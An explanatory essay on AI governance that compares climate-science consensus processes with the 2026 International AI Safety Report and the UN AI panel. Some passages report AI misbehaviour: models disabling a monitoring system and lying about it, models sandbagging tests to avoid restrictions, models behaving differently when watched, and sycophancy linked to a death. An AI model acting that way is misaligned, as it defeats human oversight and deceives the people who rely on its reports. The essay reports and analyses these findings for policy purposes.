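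Britain's AI Security Institute shows how choosing a focus can leave some harms out. When the government renamed the institute, it announced that the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, feared this would leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the UK Parliament that the institute's work had never centred on bias, and that his department handled such matters elsewhere.

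Birtwistle's worry is fair, since it is easy to say that someone else will handle a problem. But the case doesn't fit the distraction argument well. The institute kept fraud and child sexual abuse, both present harms, on its list. It put crime and national security ahead of bias, and might have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Which measures serve both concerns?

Governments negotiate over measures, and some measures are useful whichever danger comes first.

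| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe | What is left to argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn which products hurt people, and how often | Regulators learn of near misses before a larger failure | Which incidents count |
| Independent testing | Testers find biased or unreliable results | Testers find dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons | What to test for first |
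| Transparency about data, tests and known faults | People can challenge a decision that affects them | Outsiders can check a company's safety claims | What companies may keep secret |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report hidden discrimination | Staff can report a hidden safety failure | Which disclosures the law covers |

Researchers on both sides already work on several of these. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Ethics researchers have developed audits for bias and standard documents that describe a dataset or model. Safety researchers have developed risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. However, about 95% of the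 papers do not engage with the other field in any depth. Only 32 attack it outright, so the public quarrel exaggerates the hostility between the fields.

The last column of the table shows where a shared measure can become one-sided. A whistleblower law that covers only warnings of mass casualties would not protect an employee who discovers that a lending model rejects applicants by race. Testing has a similar problem, because a laboratory that spends a month checking whether a model helps with biological weapons cannot spend that month checking its Hausa translations. But both tests require access to the model before release, and governments can demand that access without first agreeing on what to test for.

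Other measures force a choice more directly. One is a rule triggered only by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for example, would cover a handful of frontier models and almost no recruitment tools, which need only a tiny fraction of that compute. This suits people worried about catastrophe, since small firms escape the paperwork, but it does nothing for people worried about discrimination. A government can add a second rule based on how people use AI, as the European Union has done, but it must then divide its inspectors between the two.

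Restrictions on open models divide people differently. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back, and users can strip out the safeguards, so people who fear catastrophe have a strong reason to restrict the most capable open models. People concerned with present harms are split, because open models help criminals produce deepfakes but also let independent researchers look for faults and adapt a model to a neglected language. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers discuss open models mainly in terms of misuse, while ethics papers focus on who is liable and accountable. Restrictions would most clearly hurt countries that cannot build or buy a frontier model and depend on free ones, so this conflict is mainly between preventing catastrophe and preserving access.

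Spending on access competes with spending on testing. Ten million dollars can buy computing time for universities or pay for a team of testers, and a poor country may not have the money for either. Spending part of the money on training local people to test models reduces the conflict, because they can look for both catastrophic and present harms.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

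These shared measures make possible what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a measure for different reasons. For instance, two judges can agree that a law is invalid without resolving their philosophical differences, even if one cares about liberty and the other about equality.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They recommend it where the underlying disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent, and cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have achieved. They propose disinformation as one subject for an agreement on AI. Someone worried about the next election and someone worried about humanity's ability to respond to a crisis can both want a public that can tell true from false. They also propose agreements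 on military AI, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and limits on using AI to manipulate people.

Stix and Maas draw their historical evidence from scientists. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers who opposed anti-missile defences largely agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to shape policy. A few cases cannot prove that unity was the cause. Stix and Maas were also writing about scholars, who have no voters to answer to or industries to protect, so the idea applies to governments only where their interests allow it.

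Suppose two delegations are negotiating a text, one concerned most with catastrophe and the other with present harms. The host proposes that companies report serious AI incidents to a national authority. Both delegations accept, without either having to persuade the other. The first wants to hear about small accidents because large ones often follow them. The second accepts because people hurt by an automated decision rarely know how many others it has hurt.

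A year later, officials have to define "serious". They consider three cases:

- During a company's internal tests, a model switches off the software that monitors it. Nobody is hurt.
- A benefits agency uses a simple model that wrongly stops payments to 3,000 families.
- Criminals use a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers.

Both delegations want to count the attack on the hospital. The first also wants to count the failed monitoring, which may be an early sign of losing control, but sees little to learn from the benefits error. The second wants to count the benefits error and asks why anyone should report an event without a victim. They also disagree about who should report, since a developer would know about the failed monitoring and a public agency would know about the benefits error. The second delegation wants reports published so that victims can use them, while the first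 fears that companies will hide near misses if every report gets press coverage.

Limited funding brings back the trade-off between catastrophic and present harms. If the authority can examine 500 reports a year and receives 5,000 about wrong decisions, a report of failed monitoring may go unread. If it accepts only reports of near misses at frontier companies, it won't help the 3,000 families.

A critic can object that these delegations agreed only on a word. Stix and Maas accept much of this. They warn that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out where the common ground ends. They also call them a stopgap, since an early deal may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They worry most about vagueness, because a text that merely asks for responsible AI makes disagreement harder to discuss without changing anything. Such a text can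 leave many risks unspecified. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes a study that found 314 categories of risk in government regulations and the policies of 16 companies.

One reply is that the details do not always have to be a compromise. The authority could run two reporting channels, one for harm done and one for near misses at frontier companies, each with its own staff. It could also use a common classification, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does when it puts crime, false information, failures of critical systems, slow social damage and catastrophe into a single scheme. Such a scheme gives every incident a place on the form, though somebody still has to pay for staff to read the forms. By that stage the authority also exists, and widening an existing office's duties is usually easier than creating a new office.

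The reply is much weaker if the delegations have only a sentence in a non-binding text, with no office or budget. Stix and Maas propose tying the agreement to a specific policy from the start, such as a certification scheme with named tests. The hard bargaining would then happen before the signing, and some delegations may refuse to sign as a result. Negotiators could check a draft by giving both sides the same ten past incidents and asking each to list the ones companies would have to report. If the hospital incident is the only one on both lists, the draft needs a second category or another month of work.

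## Does seeking consensus make scientific assessments understate the worst outcomes?

Governments that rank AI's dangers differently may still accept the same account of the evidence, which is one reason they commission scientific reports. But experts tend to disagree most about the worst outcomes, because nobody has seen them happen. If a report contains only what all its authors accept, it may make those outcomes look less likely than many of the authors think.

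Researchers have studied this problem longest in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has published assessments for long enough that some of its early projections can be compared with what happened, and those comparisons show more understatement than exaggeration. Governments are not the main cause of the understatement, and in the best-documented case the scientists themselves left the worst outcomes out of their figures.

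### How the IPCC approves a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors assess published studies in three volumes, on the physical science, on the impacts of climate change and on ways to cut emissions. Each volume has a short Summary for Policymakers, and goes through five steps:

1. The authors draft the chapters, and outside experts review them.
2. The authors revise the chapters, and experts and governments review the new draft.
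3. Governments send written comments on the draft summary, and the authors revise it.
4. Delegates and authors meet for about a week and agree every sentence of the summary. This is line-by-line approval.
5. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without debating its sentences.

Authors must answer in writing every comment they receive during the expert and government reviews, according to the IPCC's factsheet on review (2024). The volume on cutting emissions that governments approved in 2014 drew more than 38,000 comments, according to *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that observes the meetings.

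Authors attend the approval meeting to make sure that any change to the summary agrees with the chapters. The IPCC (2024) argues in its factsheet on approval that the discussion makes the summary clearer and more direct. The rules of the IPCC (2024) also require an annex describing any significant scientific differences that remain, though few ministers read annexes.

In the Associated Press's *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired the IPCC's 2014 volume on impacts, compared the process to a pair of valves. Scientists have a two-way valve that lets them move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve that only lets them move findings out. Field thought this helped explain why IPCC findings always seem "so measured and carefully couched". It would make summaries milder if governments objected to alarming findings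 more often than to reassuring ones. Low-lying island states have an interest in removing reassuring findings, but they cannot replace them with alarming ones.

### Two scales for uncertainty

IPCC authors use standard terms for uncertainty so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales.

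Confidence is how far the authors trust a finding. They grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". The level is a qualitative judgement, not a probability.

Likelihood does stand for a probability:

| Term | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
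| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood ranges overlap, so an outcome that authors call "unlikely" could have a 30% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. If they give a likelihood without a confidence level, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high.

These scales are poorly suited to the worst outcomes, because the evidence is usually limited and agreement low. Findings about them therefore usually get low confidence at best, and the guidance limits low-confidence findings to "areas of major concern". A cautious team could take this as a reason to leave out a disputed danger.

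But the guidance also encourages authors to report the extremes of a range, because an improbable event can do enormous harm. It warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. However, this advice came three years after the IPCC's most disputed treatment of a worst case.

### The missing ice in the 2007 sea-level projections

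The IPCC's 2007 summary projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending mainly on emissions. This range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", according to the table heading reproduced by RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists. Ice sheets lose ice when they melt and when the glaciers that drain them speed up and carry more ice into the sea. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone could raise the sea by three to six metres over centuries or millennia.

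The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* said that the upper ends of its ranges for sea-level rise would increase by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if ice loss from faster flow grew linearly with temperature. It added that "larger values cannot be excluded," but that too little was known to estimate their likelihood or set an upper limit.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes how the scientists writing the assessment estimated sea-level rise after parts of West Antarctica had, in the preceding decade, changed much faster than the models predicted. They added up what they could calculate reasonably well, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of mountain glaciers, and assumed that ice flow would stay roughly as it was. They could also have used the models with a warning, presented several rough estimates side by side, or called their figures a probable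 lower bound. Better methods were being developed but weren't ready by the deadline. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that the numbers for those outcomes then became fixed in policymakers' minds. It argued that now the basic science was credible, governments also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or play down.

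Solomon, Alley and colleagues, some of whom had helped write the report, replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that this was misleading and pointed to the caveats in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that readers remember numbers and often ignore the qualifications. They noted that people were frequently citing the 59 centimetres without any qualification.

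Solomon and her colleagues were right that the summary did not hide the gap. But an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs a figure, and the highest one in the summary was about 0.8 metres, even with the extra ice. The engineer cannot calculate a height from the statement that "larger values cannot be excluded".

Governments had little to do with this omission. *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to trace how scientists' earlier consensus on West Antarctica broke down between the 2001 and 2007 reports. The IPCC authors then gave no prediction instead of reporting the competing ones. Several told interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time, and it may have been, since a made-up number would also have misled the engineer.

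The IPCC's next report, in 2013, raised the sea-level projections by about 60%. *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013) reported on a new study suggesting that earlier projections had been too low. In 2021 the IPCC finally gave engineers a number they could use for the danger from ice, and governments approved it. The IPCC said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, although it had low confidence in this figure.

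### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues asked whether the sea-level case was part of a pattern. They brought together earlier evaluations by other researchers and added a few cases of their own, rather than drawing a new sample of predictions.

| Subject | IPCC projection or treatment | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and sea level, 1990 report | Central estimates | Both rose less than projected |
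| Sea level, 2001 report | Under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature, 2001 report | A range | In the upper part of the range |
| Summer sea ice in the Arctic, 2007 report | A decline | Much faster than in any model assessed |
| Greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost | Left out of the projections | Could add greatly to warming |
| Strongest hurricanes, 2007 report | Likely to intensify | Close to a later assessment by ten experts |

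Apart from the 1990 report, the projections were about right or too low. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that it arises because scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one.

Scientists are also criticized more for a false alarm than for failing to warn of a real danger. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared, so newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. An Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who discovered the Antarctic hole, told researchers that climate scientists' best guesses were often worse than what the IPCC published.

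The evidence for a general bias is suggestive but limited. It covers few cases, several of the evaluations rely on the same sea-level measurements, and a decade or two is a short time over which to test a projection for 2100. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, including that the climate may change in jumps that projections are slow to reflect.

Their explanation would also apply to a scientist writing alone, so it does not show that consensus is the cause. They suspect that groups are more cautious than individuals, but their main evidence is the 2007 decision on ice. According to *Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, some political philosophers make a different criticism, that consensus masks legitimate disagreement. This could be true even if estimates were too high as often as too low.

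### What governments removed in Berlin

Governments' influence is easiest to see in Berlin, where delegates from 107 countries met in April 2014 to approve the summary on cutting emissions. The draft contained graphs that sorted countries into four income groups. The authors said income explained a country's emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed.

Many developing countries objected to grouping countries by income. They said that the groups came from the World Bank and had no place in climate policy, that income "does not capture history", and that sorting countries by their income at one date distorted the trends. UN climate talks at the time used only two categories, developed and developing, and richer countries wanted to stop treating China like the poorest states. Business Insider's *We're Probably Doomed On Climate Because Developed Countries Can't Stop Sniping*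 reported that Bolivia's chief delegate feared the graphs would help richer countries do this.

A smaller group negotiated for three days. On the last day the authors offered to drop the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote, but several countries still refused. Delegates then deleted the graphs, the accompanying text and two references to the chapters containing the data. A section on international cooperation also shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, one of the authors, complained that governments had treated any text against their negotiating interests as unacceptable, Carbon Brief reported.

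The graphs showed who was responsible for emissions, not how bad the consequences could be, so their removal is weak evidence that governments hide worst cases. A smaller deletion at the same meeting is more relevant. At China's suggestion, delegates removed a statement that "higher temperatures cannot be excluded due to climate response uncertainties". The authors had already widened the temperature range in that paragraph to show the uncertainty, so part of the warning remained in the numbers.

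The Berlin meeting was also unusual. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments with the drafts that governments had first received. All eight had grown, by 17% to 53%. The paper also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts by purpose. The summary's authors had made 598 of them before the approval meeting. The 288 made at the meeting mostly added explanation, examples and relevance to policy, or adjusted the emphasis.

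These results complicate the image of the one-way valve, notably in a study that Field co-wrote. Governments cannot insert findings that the chapters lack, but they can persuade authors to include more of the chapters' findings in the summary. However, word counts don't measure alarm, and a summary can also grow because delegates qualify every warning. Field and his colleagues had also helped to run the process they were studying.

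Scientists can protect a controversial finding by preparing well. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed text on the "carbon budget", the maximum total of carbon dioxide the world can emit and still stay below a given temperature. According to *Changing climate change*, this text was reportedly the last part of that summary to win approval. The scientists had expected resistance and prepared their chapter accordingly. Mach and colleagues found that the passage on cumulative emissions nearly doubled in length.

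Governments continue to contest each report. In 2023, large emitters and fossil-fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened parts of another summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

### Why let governments approve the text at all?

The main defence of seeking consensus is that a government cannot easily disown a report after agreeing to every sentence. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told governments in 2009 that they had approved the report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". *Governmental Approval* recounts that Field and his fellow co-chair Vicente Barros made the same argument. In climate negotiations, a delegate who disputes the summary has to explain why her own government accepted it. A bolder report might achieve less if many countries dismissed it as the opinion of foreign academics.

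Findings deleted from the summary also remain in the chapters of the full report. The Center for American Progress pointed out that readers could still find the income data there after the Berlin meeting, but added that far more people see the summary.

The ownership that governments gain by approving a text has limits. The official record of the Berlin meeting (IPCC, 2014) lists thirteen delegations that entered reservations about the income groups, even though the graphs had already been removed from the summary. A delegation's approval also does not mean that politicians at home understand the text. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* found surprisingly little research on whether parliamentarians grasp the main messages. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke (2026) writes that approval has become harder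 as climate change has become more political, and notes that the UN's AI panel works without extensive government involvement.

The defence is also only as good as the sentence that governments approve. If it is vague enough, they have nothing to disown.

### Five experts and one sentence

An invented example shows how a vague sentence can come about without any government taking part. Five experts are writing a report on a possible disaster. They put the chance that it will happen in the next twenty years at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%. The median, or middle estimate, is 5%. The mean is much higher:

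(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 40) ÷ 5 ≈ 13.2%

The most sceptical of the five experts puts the probability of the disaster at 0.1% and the most worried puts it at 40%, so neither will sign a report that gives 5%. Everyone except the most worried expert could accept "unlikely", which means 0–33% on the IPCC's scale. All five believe that the disaster is less likely than not, but the sceptic rejects that phrase because she thinks it would make a remote danger sound almost as likely as heads in a coin toss. They can agree only to say that the disaster "cannot be ruled out".

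A minister now has to decide whether to spend $10 billion on a programme that would prevent the disaster, which would otherwise cost $100 billion. If she compares the price with the expected loss, her decision depends on which estimate she uses:

| Estimate | Expected loss | Is the programme worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | No |
| 1% | $1 billion | No |
| 5% (the median) | $5 billion | No |
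| 13.2% (the mean) | $13.2 billion | Yes |
| 20% | $20 billion | Yes |
| 40% | $40 billion | Yes |

The agreed sentence is consistent with every row, so it cannot help her decide. A single number would help more, but the median and the mean lead to opposite decisions, so experts who publish only one of them largely make the decision for her.

If they print all five estimates, the minister learns that two of the five experts would support the programme and that the experts disagree enormously. She can then ask why. Perhaps the sceptic trusts an existing safeguard that the most worried expert expects to fail. She could then spend $50 million on testing the safeguard before committing $10 billion.

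The experts should write down their estimates before they meet, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise. Otherwise the most worried expert may lower their estimate to 20% and the sceptic may raise theirs to 1% out of politeness, and the minister will see agreement that isn't based on evidence.

If the report publishes the spread, campaigners will quote the 40% and industry the 0.1%. The mean also depends on which experts take part. Without the most worried one, it falls to 6.5% and the programme no longer looks worth its price. The report therefore has to explain how the organisers chose the experts and give each expert's reasons, so that the minister can judge whether the highest estimate rests on better evidence or only on a more pessimistic temperament.

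## How do the international AI reports deal with disagreement among their experts?

Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the two international AI reports do not need line-by-line approval from governments. The scientists have the last word, so a delegation cannot delete a finding it dislikes. The scientists still disagree with one another, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main disputes and explains what causes them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) mostly presents a single view, but it states at the front that no panel member has to agree with all of it.

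| | Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN panel, July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Nominated advisers, who commented on a draft | Appointed the members by a vote |
| Who wrote it | A team of more than 30, led by the chair | The 40 members, with drafting help from UN staff |
| Who had the last word | The writers, with final responsibility on the chair | The panel |
| Subject | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
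| Policy recommendations | None | None, under its mandate |
| Outside review | Experts, companies and civil society, before publication | Wider consultation planned afterwards |

### Who has the last word in the Safety Report?

The second edition came out in February 2026, about a year after the first. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback on a draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to adopt, and Bengio, as chair, had final responsibility. IPCC authors must answer every comment in writing. Bengio and colleagues describe no such duty for their report, so outsiders cannot see which objections the writers turned down.

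This procedure lets people with opposed views work on one text. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who considers human extinction a real possibility, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that AI is a normal technology. Working together is easier because the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio, or of any supporting government.

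A government therefore risks little by taking part and takes on few commitments. Bengio cannot tell governments that the findings are theirs, as the IPCC's chair could. British and Indian ministers did write forewords praising the work and setting out their own priorities. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data.

For the 2026 edition, the writers narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They sort eight risks into three groups:

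- **Malicious use:** criminal uses such as fraud and fake sexual images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable results and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

The reports group risks by how the harm arises, so each group can include both present harms and possible catastrophes. They put fraud in the same group as biological weapons, and made-up answers in the same group as loss of control. The writers therefore don't have to say whether present harms or possible catastrophes matter more.

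Narrowing the subject was still a choice about priorities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio explains that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the narrower report complements the UN panel's work. Both reasons are sensible, but a government that worries most about discrimination now has to look elsewhere for analysis of it. Loss of control gets eight pages, more than any of the other seven risks.

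### How do the writers describe a dispute?

The section on loss of control states that "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." Bengio and colleagues write that the danger depends on AI systems having abilities that could defeat human control, a tendency to use them that way, and enough access to do harm. Some sceptics think systems will never become capable enough, while others think monitoring will catch bad behaviour in time. Both groups call a catastrophe implausible, but different evidence would change their minds.

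The writers also set out how far the evidence supports each condition. In one laboratory test, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers. The writers concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Their evidence ends in December 2025, and the finding about long tasks quickly became outdated.

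Another disputed passage concerns work: "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts." Some expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, while others expect much lower employment and wages. The report attributes much of the disagreement to whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people can. It also cites studies in the United States and Denmark that found no effect on total employment, and other studies that found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Both findings can be true, because a small group can lose work without noticeably changing total employment.

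On biological weapons, the problem is more a lack of evidence than disagreement among experts. Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, but the writers find it hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still hinders attackers.

Explaining why experts disagree is more useful than finding wording vague enough for all of them to accept. But "varies greatly" could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters. The report cites six sources for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that such outcomes are implausible, but these counts don't show how many experts hold each view. It could have used the late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which had asked about outcomes as bad as extinction. The report doesn't avoid forecasts on principle, since it uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios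 for future capabilities.

### Why did the United States not back the 2026 edition?

The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce among its supporters, but the United States is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version. The department did not answer a journalist's question about the decision, and the reason remains unknown.

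The United States may have disliked the report's content, or it may simply have been withdrawing from international commitments. Withdrawal fits the timing, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. But it endorsed the New Delhi declaration later in February, so it was not refusing every international text on AI. Dislike of the content is also an incomplete explanation, because the disclaimer meant that American support would not have committed the government to any finding. Even so, an administration that wants to talk about opportunity might prefer not to be named as a supporter of a report about risk.

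The decision could not stop publication, because the report does not need unanimity. American academics still helped write it, and American companies reviewed the draft. But the decision weakens the report politically, because a foreign diplomat who raises the findings in Washington can no longer point out that an American nominee helped review them. This matters because most of the leading developers are American.

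### How did the UN choose its forty experts?

The United States opposed the UN panel, which its representative told the General Assembly in February 2026 was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than on technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection was to the UN's authority and did not depend on which AI risks the panel might emphasise.

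Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments, as did Russia and China. The 117 votes in favour were a large majority of those cast but came from only about 61% of the UN's 193 members, because 72 countries neither voted nor abstained. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Although the US government opposed the panel, two of the forty members are American, which is more than most countries that voted in favour have.

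The debate also showed that developing and developed countries wanted to protect the panel from different kinds of influence. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, asked for these countries to be fairly included in decisions about AI. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to be heard. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, asked the panel's members to uphold scientific excellence and independence. Britain urged them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

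Both sides had reason to worry. When China asks for one subject to come first, a government is telling scientists what matters. But independent experts may still neglect poor countries if most of them live in rich ones and study rich countries' problems. The panel's design gives both sides something. Governments appointed the members, who come from all five UN regions and include eight from African countries. Each member then promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

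### What does "broad consensus" mean in the UN report?

In a disclaimer to its preliminary report, the United Nations panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The panel first met in March 2026 and published the report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

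This disclaimer lets the panel include strong statements that some members reject, while those members stay on the panel. If every member had to accept every sentence, the members most sceptical about catastrophe could veto any strong statement about it, and someone else could veto a strong statement about discrimination.

But readers cannot tell which sentences lack some members' support, or how many members disagree, so a government that dislikes a finding can suppose that it is one of the disputed ones. The panel could have added short notes of dissent, since its mandate includes documenting disagreements as well as consensus. The panel's account of its process lists the meetings but does not explain how members settled their differences, which Britain had asked to know.

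On some subjects, the panel describes disagreement well. It reports economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation, in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters, in which most of the disagreement remained even when respondents considered the same scenario for AI progress. The experts disagree mostly about how labour markets will adjust, so a government cannot expect better forecasts of AI's abilities to settle the economic argument.

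In its passages on loss of control, the United Nations panel writes that the risk grows significantly as AI agents gain more freedom to act, and that reliable methods of control are lacking. It does not mention that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, although a report overseen by Bengio, its co-chair, had noted this disagreement five months earlier.

Part of the explanation may be that the panel's claims are modest enough for a sceptic to accept. For example, the panel says there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions. That statement, like the five experts' "cannot be ruled out", is true whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 40%.

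### Present harms beside loss of control

The panel discusses present harms and possible catastrophes together without stating which should worry governments more. In one sentence, it lists "bias, AI-initiated deception, sycophancy and loss of control" as prominent risks. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them, even when they are wrong or in danger. The summary describes AI-generated child abuse images and deaths linked to sycophancy, then turns to "catastrophic outcomes" in the next paragraph.

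The panel's report still shows some priorities. The panel writes that it focuses on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, so it must have judged others less pressing. Sycophancy gets a separate box with the story of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot urged him to "come home". Loss of control gets a lettered paragraph in a section on agents and shorter mentions elsewhere. The Safety Report divides its space between these risks very differently.

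The General Assembly limited the panel's mandate to non-military AI, so the panel does not discuss autonomous weapons and treats the military side of biological and chemical misuse as outside its remit. Two governments can therefore agree with everything the panel writes and still disagree about military AI, one of AI's most dangerous uses.

The panel also lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment, and biological attacks by terrorists or other private groups. Loss of control is not on the list, but the list gives only examples, so the omission may mean nothing. A reader who compares the list with the Safety Report could still wrongly conclude that scientists know more about losing control of AI than about AI's effect on electricity demand.

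### The evidence dilemma

Both groups use the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem every government faces with AI. A government that acts before the evidence is clear may choose a measure that doesn't work or does harm, and then struggle to replace it. If it waits for proof, people may be harmed before it acts.

Rules based on training compute are an example of acting early. Legislators chose thresholds when larger training runs were the main way to improve a model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now also improve results by letting a model use more computing power when it answers a question. A model can therefore become more capable without crossing the threshold.

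Biological weapons show the danger of waiting for conclusive proof of a risk, since only an attack would provide it. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. The companies had no proof that anyone would succeed in misusing the models, but they released them with extra safeguards.

The speed of AI development makes the dilemma worse. Suppose that a legislature commissions research on today's agents and passes a law two years later. If the software tasks that agents can handle keep doubling in length at the pace the United Nations panel reported, every four to seven months, they will have grown by a factor of

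2^(24/7) ≈ 11 at the slower rate, or 2^(24/4) = 64 at the faster one.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. After two years, the length of those tasks would grow to between five and a half and 32 hours. By December 2026 agents were already often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, although "often" is a looser standard than "reliably".

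More time does not always bring better evidence, either. A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Models have also scored lower on tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Companies design most of the safety tests and decide which results to share, so the UN panel concludes that assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". A government that waits without demanding access to models may still lack the evidence it needs years later.

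This suggests that governments could ease the dilemma by starting with measures that produce evidence. They lose relatively little from incident reporting and independent testing if the danger turns out to be small, and they can change these measures later. The panel notes that aviation and medicine already have independent assessment, and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". But reports and tests only help if somebody can act on them in time. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

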